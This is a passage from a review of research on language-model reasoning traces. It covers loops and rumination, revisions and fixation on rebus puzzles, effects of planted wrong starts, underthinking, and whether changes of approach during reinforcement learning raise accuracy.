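In the four-stage model, exploration comes after an impasse and verification after the solution. Li, Fan and colleagues tested for a typical order of steps by dividing each trace into equal parts and averaging across traces. Reading, analysis, planning and exploration were most common early on, calculation peaked in the middle, and verification rose steadily towards the end. The late verification fits the four-stage model, but the early exploration doesn't, because it comes before most of the work that could have failed.

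Averages like these can hide what happens in a single trace. The average would show a smooth rise in verification even if every trace alternated between trying and checking, with slightly longer checks each time. Li, Fan and colleagues therefore also searched for short patterns of labels that distinguish reasoning traces from ordinary responses. The patterns that best did so were loops, such as exploration followed by monitoring, monitoring followed by exploration, and verification followed by more exploration, where a check often led to another idea instead of an answer.

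Part of this result comes from the length of the texts, because the analysis recorded only whether a pattern occurred at least once in each. Suppose a pattern has a 1% chance of occurring at any point. A 20-sentence answer would have a 17% chance of containing it, and a 400-sentence trace a 98% chance, even if both were equally prone to loops. The result shows that reasoning traces contain loops, but not how much of each trace they fill.

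Li, Kargupta and colleagues studied order by following the most common link from each element to the next. Their method never returns to an element it has already visited, so it can't reveal loops. Models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts, while successful traces tended to begin by picking out the relevant details. When the researchers put the more successful order into the prompt, the five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the five weakest lost 3.6 points overall. Strong models can apparently take more care over how they represent a problem than they usually do. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers for these problems, so some of the gain may come from answers that sounded more like Claude's.

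*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* deals with loops by dividing traces into longer cycles. GPT-4o labeled 400 of R1's traces, and the researchers checked the results. R1 first restates the problem, then breaks it into parts and works through to a first answer in what is called the bloom cycle. It then goes through a series of reconstruction cycles, in which it reconsiders something it has already done, before committing to a final answer. The bloom cycle is usually the longest. Later cycles tend to get shorter, with an occasional long one when R1 tries a new way of breaking up the problem.

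One trace concerns eight people sitting at a round table, with Pierre, Rosa and Thomas next to each other and rotations counting as the same seating. If the three friends form a block, there are six units to arrange, which gives 5! = 120 seatings. The friends can swap places within the block in 6 ways, so the answer is

120 × 6 = 720

R1 reached 720 in its first cycle. It then tried fixing Pierre's seat and got 240, which is the number of seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. It compared the two answers repeatedly and returned to 240 in cycle 13. In cycle 18 it started a new formula but dropped it. In cycle 20 it fixed Pierre's seat again and got 480.

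This trace contains real changes of approach, but the first came after a correct solution, not after an impasse. The later cycles mostly returned to ideas that R1 had already tried, which the researchers call rumination. They measured it partly by counting repeated five-word sequences, which became more common as problems got harder. Harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, and longer texts contain more repetition, so the measure may exaggerate the trend. But R1 also ruminated on a problem it solved easily. The problem was how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half that much white. R1 found the answer, three, and then checked three times whether "half that much" could mean something else.

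People working on the five-square problem also often repeated themselves, but they did so because they had not found the answer, whereas R1 often repeats itself when it already has an answer. R1's expressions of confidence don't help explain when it stops, since it may produce one and then re-examine the same point.

A repeated loop of trying and checking describes the order of steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces much better than the four-stage model does. The same is probably true of Qwen3, which goes through similar cycles and, on easy problems, spends most of its effort checking. But it isn't true of every reasoning model. In a preliminary comparison, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which are open rather than summarized, were much shorter than DeepSeek-R1's and lacked both the repeated checks and the alternative solutions. Evidently a model can work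 through competition mathematics without writing anything that looks like getting stuck.

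## Getting stuck and getting out: what models do after noticing a conflict

When a model writes that something in its working is wrong, it may fix the mistake, keep its answer, or replace it with another wrong one. Counts of labelled sentences don't distinguish these outcomes, because they don't record whether the answer improved. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tracked how eleven models' answers changed as they worked on 400 rebus puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English. A rebus encodes a word or phrase in the shapes, positions and sounds of the things it shows. Psychologists have long used rebuses as insight problems, because the solver often has to give up the ordinary way of reading a picture or text.

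Models also revise their ideas more often on rebuses than on math problems. In a pilot with ten models, Guo and colleagues found 63 real revisions in 120 attempts at rebuses, 38 in 119 attempts at AIME 2024 problems, and only 3 in 120 attempts at MATH500, another set of competition problems.

### Scoring a revision

One puzzle shows the letters M and A inside a large E, and the answer is Maine (M, A, "in", E). Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "M and A in E", which led it to "man-in-the-moon". It then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and arrived at Maine.

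Guo and colleagues divide the working into steps and record three things after each one: the candidate answers, the evidence the model has used, and how well the two fit together. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the average of the three is the quality of the model's position at that moment. Before its revision, Gemini had the wrong answer. It had found the letters and noticed where they were, but had only half worked out how to use them, and its guess only partly fit them:

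before = (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.33

after = (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1

A revision counts as substantive if the model already had an idea; something identifiable prompted it to reconsider; the answer, evidence or fit changed in an important way; and the model tied that change to evidence in the puzzle. Gemini's first revision meets these conditions. Shortly afterwards it wrote "Let us reconsider" but spelled out Maine again, so it revised nothing.

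Each substantive revision then has one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Functional | Finds a better position and keeps it |
| Missed | Finds a better position but does not keep it |
| Unresolved | Reconsiders, finds nothing better and adopts no change |
| Ineffective | Adopts a change that makes its position no better or worse |
| Regressive | Adopts a change that makes its position worse |

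A model can improve its position without reaching the right answer, for example by spotting an overlooked clue, which can raise its evidence score. Gemini 2.5 Flash started and ended with the wrong answer in 250 traces, and 171 of those contained at least one functional revision.

### From a conflict to a better answer

Every model lost some of the better positions it found, from 7.7% of them for GPT-5.5 to 60.2% for ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro. Models also often noticed a conflict, such as a clue their answer could not explain, but made no functional revision afterwards. Among traces with a conflict, the share where this happened ranged from 32.7% for Qwen 3.8 Max to 66.9% for MiniMax M3.

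| Model | Puzzles solved | Traces that note a conflict | Of these, traces with a functional revision afterwards | Of these, traces that keep the old answer without one | Better positions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 36.2% | 77.8% | 47.6% | 20.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 57.2% | 38.0% | 67.3% | 26.0% | 75.5% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 41.2% | 62.8% | 59.0% | 13.5% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.2% | 56.8% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 57.3% |

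Qwen 3.7 Plus noticed conflicts twice as often as Qwen 3.8 Max but solved far fewer puzzles. One reason is that its first answers were wrong more often, so there were more conflicts to notice. Where the researchers could compare a model's first and final answers, the first was right 31.6% of the time for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 50.0% for Qwen 3.8 Max. The newer model may also recover better from wrong first answers. On 68 puzzles where both models started with a wrong answer, Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 10 and Qwen 3.7 Plus corrected 4.

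Doubao 2.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 noticed conflicts about equally often, but Kimi more often kept the answer it had just found fault with. Doubao gave up its old answer more readily, but it then lost 653 of the 1,084 better positions it found. This may be partly because Doubao left some of its working unfinished. Of the 216 traces in which it settled on an early answer, 84 have no usable final answer, and the early answer was already right in 40 of those 84. Doubao's traces were also about five times as long as Kimi's, which gave it more chances both to improve and to lose an improvement.

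The conflict figures make models look worse than they are, because when a model doubts a correct answer and rightly keeps it, its trace can still count as having no functional revision. In the cases Guo and colleagues later used for an experiment, the doubted answer was correct in 22 of 82 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 31 of 75 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

Even so, models rarely went from a wrong answer to the right one. Across all eleven models combined, the first answer was wrong in 1,560 traces, and the model corrected it in 115 of them (7%). Models also dropped 33 of the 744 answers that were right at first. Of the 826 correct final answers, only 14% came after a wrong first answer, and the rest were right from the start.

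The labels are only moderately reliable, because language models did most of the labelling. Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5, which were also among the models tested, separately labelled 50 traces. They agreed on whether a trace contained a conflict in 94% of cases, but agreed less well on exactly where revisions occurred. In a separate check, people identified 62 functional revisions in 110 traces. The full set of criteria found 49 of these and added 11 false ones. A simple search for signs of reflection, such as the word "wait", found 48 but added 37 false ones, so nearly half of its matches were wrong.

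Comparisons across all eleven models are weaker still, because the average working ranged from 105 characters for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 19,200 for Kimi K3. A sentence or two leaves little room to notice a conflict, and GPT-5.6 Sol noted one in 11% of its traces, compared with 78% for Kimi K3. The text is also not always a reasoning trace in the usual sense, because the prompt asked for step-by-step working as part of the response, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 ran with extended reasoning turned off.

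### Starting again without the earlier working

A model may keep a wrong answer because its earlier working is still in its context, much as DeepSeek-Prover copied its own failed proofs. Guo and colleagues tested this with the two Qwen models. They cut each trace just after the first clear conflict and let the model continue with or without its earlier working. In both cases the model still had the picture and the task. When they removed the working, they left a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

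| Result after the conflict | Qwen 3.7 Plus, working kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, working removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, working kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, working removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer: keeps it | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Wrong answer: corrects it | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Right answer: loses it | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

Removing the earlier working made both models much less likely to keep a wrong answer. The rate fell by 31.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 38.6 for Qwen 3.8 Max, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. Corrections rose much less, from 10.0% to 18.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus (five more corrections) and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Qwen 3.8 Max (two more). Chance could easily explain both increases.

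The models usually replaced one wrong answer with another. Without its earlier working, Qwen 3.8 Max neither kept nor corrected its answer in 33 of 44 cases, compared with 18 when it had the working. Both models also abandoned more right answers when the working was removed. Across all cases, removing it changed the number of right answers from 27 to 29 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 32 to 29 for Qwen 3.8 Max.

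Guo and colleagues also had the models make three separate attempts and then choose an answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced the right answer at least once in 16 of the 60 cases without the earlier working, twice as many as with it. But it had some trouble recognising the right answer, choosing it in only 10 of the 16, and so did no better than with a single attempt. The newer Qwen 3.8 Max found the right answer in 9 of 44 cases, with or without the earlier working, and chose it every time, so its trouble was mainly in finding the answer.

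Keeping an answer after finding evidence against it looks much like human fixation, and removing the earlier working is a crude version of taking a break. One explanation for incubation is that a misleading idea fades during the break, letting the solver see the problem afresh. Removing the idea made these models less likely to stick with it but seldom led them to the solution. Ohlsson's theory would predict this if the model dropped its answer but still represented the puzzle in the same way. The comparison is limited because people don't forget everything during a break, and nobody gives them a summary of what went wrong. Removing the working also made the text much shorter, so the wrong idea may not have been the only thing holding the models back.

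Models benefited more from a description of the picture than from a hint about the type of trick. On 100 of the puzzles, adding a written description raised the score from 47% to 61% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, from 63% to 73% for Qwen 3.8 Max and from 39% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8. Adding the hint as well changed the scores by only +5, +1 and −2 points, respectively. Some apparent fixation may therefore be a failure to see a clue. But the descriptions also help the solver interpret the picture, because they pick out the details that matter. One mentions a large character meaning "step" and a star with curved lines trailing behind it.

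### A wrong start

If earlier text can hold a model back, planting a mistake in that text should lower the model's score. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested this on six types of grid puzzle. In one type, Bridges, the solver connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number and all the islands form one network. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 94% of the easy Bridges puzzles but only 40% of the hard ones.

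Maniparambil and colleagues first had GPT-5-mini label the errors in 750 of DeepSeek V3.2's traces, 455 of which ended in a wrong answer. In 32% of those 455, DeepSeek settled on a provably wrong arrangement and stayed with it for at least three steps, which the researchers call premature commitment. Because frequent errors aren't necessarily harmful, they then ran an experiment to find out which errors mattered.

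The model was asked to continue from either roughly the first 15% of a correct solution or a wrong start that broke no obvious rule. Across 300 puzzles of each type, accuracy was lower with the wrong start than with the correct one, by 20.8 percentage points on Bridges and by 11.3 on Undead, in which the solver places monsters among mirrors. The model was free to go back and start again, but it often failed to recover. The correct start had given it little advantage over working from scratch, so most of the drop must come from the wrong start.

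Breaking a rule was a much rarer error, found in 4% of the wrong traces. But planting one broken rule lowered performance on Undead by 11.3 points, as much as the wrong start did, and on Bridges by 10.6 points, about half as much. This experiment is better evidence of harm from earlier text than the rebus experiment, because it has more cases and the researchers controlled the mistake. However, it covers only one model and two types of puzzle.

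Maniparambil and colleagues tried 11 prompting conditions on Bridges, including instructions to plan and examples of recovering from mistakes, and none significantly improved the score on hard puzzles. Changing the notation sometimes helped. Writing the grid as rows of numbers instead of drawing it with text characters raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Bridges from 58% to 95%, but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score on Undead from 44% to 18%.

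The puzzles were identical in both notations, so these models can fail because of how a problem is represented, even when they are able to solve it. Ohlsson explained why competent people get stuck in the same way, but the people in his experiments found the better representation themselves, whereas the researchers gave it to Gemini.

### Leaving a good idea too soon

A model can also fail by abandoning a good start. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They found that when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, tried AIME 2024 problems, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and involved 418% more changes of approach.

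This could mean only that the models were lost and trying everything, so the researchers checked whether the abandoned ideas were any good. One language model divided each trace at its changes of approach. Two others, given the correct answer, judged whether each idea could lead to it. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one idea judged able to do so. In one trace, QwQ had a workable idea in the first 411 tokens, then used another 7,270 on other ideas and ended with a guess.

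The 70% figure is probably too high. In a test on ideas whose outcome was known, the judges accepted about 18% of the bad ones. If their errors were independent, a trace with eight bad ideas and no good ones would still have an 80% chance of passing:

1 − 0.82⁸ ≈ 0.80

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested whether switching ideas too soon hurts accuracy by making words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each new idea, cutting their odds by a factor of about 20. QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although it used fewer of these words (5.7 per response instead of 13.8). QwQ therefore seems to have missed some correct answers by switching too soon, and DeepSeek-R1 very few.

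*SmartSwitch* (2025) also found underthinking to be more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. Researchers still regard it as a problem, and *SteadyThought* (2026) describes a way to train models to stay with promising ideas. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) report related evidence from newer models on 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved. The open models in that study changed strategy more often on harder problems, and weaker models did so more often than stronger ones. But this would also happen if models switched because none of their ideas were working.

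A model could show underthinking and fixation at the same time, although they sound like opposites. Someone working on III = III + III can quickly try changing one numeral after another while still assuming that the plus sign must stay. Researchers would miss that shared assumption if they counted changes of approach without also looking at what the approaches have in common.

### Less effort on harder puzzles

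Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models work less on puzzles that are too hard for them. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. As the puzzles grew, models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 at first produced longer traces. Around the size where accuracy fell to nearly zero, the traces started getting shorter, although the models were mostly well below their length limit.

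The paper caused a dispute, much of it about whether the fall in accuracy showed a failure of reasoning. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat. Lawsen also cited outputs in which models stopped listing Tower of Hanoi moves, with a note that this was to save space. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a small number of trials.

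Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, added that small errors build up over a long solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. It would complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time:

0.99³¹ ≈ 0.73

0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08

Accuracy could therefore collapse without any change in how the model works. These are good objections to reading the collapse as proof that models cannot reason, but they don't fully explain why the traces got shorter. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and several of the models had a limit of 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the models stopped well before reaching their limits, and suggests that they misestimate how many tokens they have available.

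Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, largely removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, and it used fewer tokens per request on the sizes it could not solve. When the researchers used only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini instead used the most tokens on the puzzles it had the most trouble with, which had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat. It could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs when the boat had four seats.

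Later models show both patterns. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that the number of tokens GPT-5.2 used on several simple tasks rose in step with their size, while its accuracy stayed almost perfect. Because GPT-5.2 could solve these tasks, the result doesn't show what happens when a task is too hard. The study by Wang, Motwani and colleagues is more relevant, because its failed attempts got shorter as the problems got harder. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average length of a failed attempt fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving up early may be sensible on a problem that no one has solved.

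A model may also give up on a problem that can be solved. In tests by Khan and colleagues, o4-mini without tools described some solvable River Crossing puzzles as "logically impossible". When it could run code, it tried a version with 20 pairs, found by simulation that its first plan failed, and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, also with code, carried out its first plan without noticing that it was flawed, which Khan and colleagues compare to human fixation. These are single cases, but they suggest that a model may change course more successfully when something other than its own reasoning shows that it is wrong.

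### Which of these patterns is an impasse

A solver at an impasse has run out of new ideas, so underthinking isn't an impasse. Neither is a missed revision, where the model has a better idea and loses it. Premature commitment happens too early to count as one, since the model still appears to be making progress, like a person drawing the first line of the nine-dot problem. Falling effort describes the length of a whole attempt, and the model may never get stuck in a short attempt.

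A statement that the model is giving up is a better candidate for an impasse, at least a reported one. DeepSeek V3.2 said it could not continue, asked for a solver or otherwise gave up in 76% of its wrong traces on the grid puzzles. Wang, Liu and colleagues would count a statement like "I give up" as underthinking, but none of these traces was shorter than 22,000 tokens, so the model had not given up immediately. People who failed the five-square problem pressed the "I'm stuck" button throughout, whereas the model gave up mostly in traces close to the length limit. In some of these traces, it may therefore have given up because it was running out of tokens rather than ideas.

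Repetition is the best sign of a behavioural impasse. In 33% of the wrong traces, DeepSeek V3.2 repeated nearly the same moves from the same position. Inserting two rounds of failed moves into its earlier text did not lower its accuracy, so a little repetition is probably a symptom of being stuck rather than the cause. That fits the human account, in which a poor representation causes the impasse and the solver repeats moves as a result. Two rounds are too few to show what a long loop would do.

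The clearest example comes from a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns. In most trials, the copies followed the rules but moved the disks back and forth indefinitely. These loops never ended in an insight, but they closely resemble what Fedor and colleagues looked for in people, a run of moves that leads to no new position.

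On the rebuses, the closest match to an impasse occurs when a model notices a conflict, finds no better answer and returns to the same wrong one. This deserves to be called an impasse with fixation. Unlike with the endless loop, models sometimes got out of it. With their earlier working still in view, the two Qwen models went from a conflict over a wrong answer to the right one in 11 of 104 cases.

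## Changes of approach counted during training, and whether they raise accuracy

When the two Qwen models found fault with a wrong answer to a rebus, they seldom went on to find the right one. That result doesn't show whether changing approach helps in general, or whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do it. Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University studied both questions in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, using more than a million traces. They found that changes of approach were rare, did not become more common with training and usually came with wrong answers, and concluded that they are symptoms of unstable reasoning. Their counts are good evidence that a change of approach is no sign of success in small models, but much weaker evidence that it does any harm, because a model may change approach mainly when something has already gone wrong.

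### Three kinds of puzzle at twenty checkpoints

The study used mathematics problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems; 130 cryptic crossword clues; and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle much like the car game that Jones gave to people. The crossword clues are the closest to insight problems, because the misleading wording of each clue hides instructions for building the answer. In "Shoe liner at home on fish (6)", the solver has to stop looking for a scene that makes sense and join "in" (at home) to "sole" (a fish) to make "insole".

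D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on each kind of problem, using the group-scoring method that DeepSeek used. At each of 20 checkpoints, each copy wrote eight responses to every problem at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. This produced 723,200 traces. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, produced another 320,000 on mathematics.

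To find changes of approach, a program first searched each trace for a reconsideration phrase. If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had really switched plans. A trace with no such phrase normally counted as having no change.

The definition of an "Aha!" moment applies to a problem *q* and a checkpoint *k*. It has three conditions, the first two of which must hold at every earlier checkpoint *i*:

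1. P*ᵢ*(correct | *q*) < δ₁
2. P*ᵢ*(change | *q*) < δ₂
3. P*ₖ*(correct | *q*, change) − P*ₖ*(correct | *q*) > δ₃

The model must previously have failed on the problem and rarely changed approach, and changes must now be associated with better accuracy. The researchers choose a threshold for each of these three conditions. They tried 0, 1/8 and 2/8 for the first two and accepted any gain above zero for the third.

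With only eight traces per checkpoint, one success can be enough to meet the definition. In all five of the paper's mathematics examples, one trace in eight changed approach, and it was the only one marked correct. Accuracy was therefore 100% among traces that changed approach and 12.5% overall, a gain of 87.5 percentage points. But a model can produce one success by luck. If every trace has a constant 2% chance of being right, all 40 traces from the first five checkpoints will fail 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45). A lucky trace at the sixth checkpoint would then qualify if it also changed approach. The definition therefore doesn't rule out success through repeated attempts.

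Even so, few cases met it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at the highest temperature, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* reports a share of between 0.45% and 2.80% of all problem-checkpoint pairs, depending on the thresholds. The true share may be lower still, because some of the paper's counts seem to include cases with no gain. In one of its tables, mathematics traces that count as "Aha!" moments at this temperature are right only 2.4% of the time. If the third condition had held in every case, each checkpoint would have had at least one right trace out of eight, and the figure would be at least 12.5%.

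### Rare changes, mostly in wrong answers

Most of the analysis concerns ordinary changes of approach, which appeared in 6.3% of traces overall. The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the same problems without further training.

| Model and problems | Traces with a change | Right without a change | Right with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
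| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

In the paper's combined results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the three kinds of problem, 2.57% of traces with a change of approach were right, compared with 16.44% of those without. This comparison is misleading because 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles. The model solved only about one in 4,000 of these puzzles overall, and an even smaller share when it changed approach.

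Suppose changing approach made no difference on any kind of problem, so that traces with a change were right exactly as often as other traces of the same kind. Their combined accuracy would be

(1,015 × 9.7% + 8,467 × 32.2% + 45,818 × 0.02%) ÷ 55,300 ≈ 5.1%

where the first number in each product is the number of traces with a change. Traces without a change would be right about 16% of the time. Most of the gap would therefore appear even if changes had no effect at all.

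The gap in mathematics doesn't have this problem, but hard problems could explain part of it, since they probably lead to more changes of approach as well as more mistakes. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3 for the 1.5B model and from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

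Traces on the same problem can also differ in how well they start. Suppose 80 of 100 traces start well, and 90% of these reach the right answer. The other 20 start badly. Ten of them change approach, which gives them a 30% chance of success, and ten carry on, with a 5% chance. Changing approach makes a trace with a bad start six times as likely to succeed. Yet only 30% of the traces with a change are right, compared with 81% of those without:

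(72 + 0.5) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.81

A fair test would compare traces that share the same bad start. The study didn't do this, so it can't show that the changes of approach caused the lower accuracy.

The results for uncertain traces fit this explanation. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probabilities over many possible next tokens. Among the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, those with a change of approach were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one. Among the rest, the gap was 22.9 points. The gap would be smaller for uncertain traces if more of them were in trouble anyway, with or without a change.

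Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a more neutral result with a much larger model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, they had DeepSeek-R1-Zero write 100 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems, then compared responses to the same problem in which the model did and didn't reflect on its working. On nearly half of the problems, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than the others. That is roughly what would happen if reflection had no effect. But if R1-Zero reflects more when it is having difficulty, equal accuracy could also mean that reflection helps it recover.

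### What the detector counted

In their instructions to the models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro encouraged reconsideration. In the crossword prompt, they told the model to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed. They also included a worked example in which the solver rejects a first idea and then finds the answer. The example's clue, "Shoe liner at home on fish", was also one of the test clues.

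In one of the paper's examples of a crossword "Aha!", the model responds to this clue by copying the prompt's solution nearly word for word, including the label "wrong path" for the rejected idea. In another, the model writes that its attempt "fails definition, so we must rethink", which closely follows the prompt, and then derives SCARE by substituting SCARE for SCARE. Both are clear cases of imitation, although the answers are right.

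Copying could also explain why changes seemed to help on crosswords. Only about 200 crossword traces both changed approach and were right, and the insole clue alone accounts for 640 traces. When the researchers compared traces on the same clue, the advantage fell from 10.5 percentage points to 3.3, which chance could easily explain. The advantage also depended on temperature, with a gain of 28 points at the lowest and a loss of 4.5 at the highest. Another table, for the same number of traces, shows changes lowering crossword accuracy by 6.2 points overall. The crossword results therefore don't support a conclusion either way.

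Some of the mathematics examples are equally doubtful. In one, the model calculates an angle of −40°, writes that an angle should be positive, and answers 40. This counts as a change of approach, but the model only dropped a minus sign. In two others, the printed answers are −1/27 and −1/8, but the correct answers are 27 and 1/8. Five examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the definition.

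GPT-4o's judgements matched the majority view of human volunteers well (a kappa of 0.79), but this was tested on only 20 traces. Pairs of volunteers agreed much less with each other (0.42), so the concept itself is hard to apply. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of judge can reverse a trend. Human experts found that the share of sentences in which the model OLMo-3 revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% after it. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, even though they agreed reasonably well with the experts' labels on individual sentences (a kappa of 0.64). A second model's labels showed a rise. A finding that changes of approach did not become more common during training therefore needs human checks on more than 20 traces.

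Short traces also leave little room for a change of approach. The mathematics prompt limited the Qwen and Llama models to 750 tokens, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 9,000 on the competition problems in the study of labelled sentences. GPT-4o also saw only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any later change. The search for reconsideration phrases is probably a smaller problem. People read 100 of the small model's mathematics responses that contained none of the phrases and found no changes of approach. But that check doesn't cover larger models, which may change approach without announcing it.

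The paper gives two different rates for how often DeepSeek-R1 changes its approach. The main text reports changes in 0.00% to 0.25% of the model's mathematics traces and calls this extremely small. The tables list 188 to 207 changes per 4,000 traces, or about 5%, and the appendix repeats this figure. The higher rate is more likely to be right, because the counts and percentages match. The lower one may be left over from an earlier analysis.

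Even the higher rate may be weak evidence of how R1 normally works. R1 got only about 53% of the MATH-500 problems right in this study, while Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% for a smaller model trained on R1's output. Something in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or a length limit, probably lowered R1's accuracy.

The training also improved the 1.5B model only slightly, raising its accuracy on mathematics from 31% to 35% after 950 steps, a far smaller gain than R1-Zero made on AIME 2024. If reinforcement learning does teach models to change approach usefully, the effect might not show in a model that learned so little. The results are reasonable evidence about small models under tight length limits, but they don't rule out a different effect from longer training of larger models.

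### Asking for a second attempt

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested whether telling the model to reconsider raises its accuracy. After each response, they gave the model the same problem again with an added line: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. On crosswords it rose by less than half a percentage point, and on Rush Hour it stayed near zero.

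On the second try, 50,574 answers went from wrong to right and 23,500 went from right to wrong. If the model had simply answered again with the same chances as before, these counts would have been about equal, so luck alone doesn't explain the gain. But every version of the added line asked the model to reconsider, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those words from the effect of answering a second time with some other prompt.

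The paper describes the gains as consistent, but Llama got worse.

| Model, on mathematics | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |

The smallest model was as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose overall only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Qwen2.5-7B seemed to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones to some extent. Llama was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

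The same arithmetic largely explains why the 1.5B model gained more when it was uncertain. Accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points on the most uncertain fifth of its mathematics responses and by 5.8 on the rest. At first, only 19.7% of the uncertain responses were right, compared with 35.9% of the others. If the model corrected 23% of wrong answers and changed 23% of right answers to wrong ones in both groups, the gains would be about 14 and 6.5 points. Uncertainty therefore helps in choosing which answers to retry, but the model may be no better at reconsidering when it is unsure.

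Prompted reconsideration differs from spontaneous insight. A person at an impasse has to find a new way of seeing the problem, and many of the matchstick solvers did so without help. Here the researchers prompted the model to reconsider at a fixed point, whether or not it was stuck. A correct second answer may also come from the same method with a slip corrected. The experiment shows that small models can often solve problems they have just got wrong, but repeated attempts would explain this just as well as restructuring.

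### Habits that models have before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's original report did not establish whether the base model already wrote reconsideration phrases. In their pilot study, Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to a range of smaller base models and looked for such phrases in the responses. Qwen2.5 models, which many groups had used to repeat DeepSeek's training, already wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". Llama-3.1-8B wrote no such phrases.

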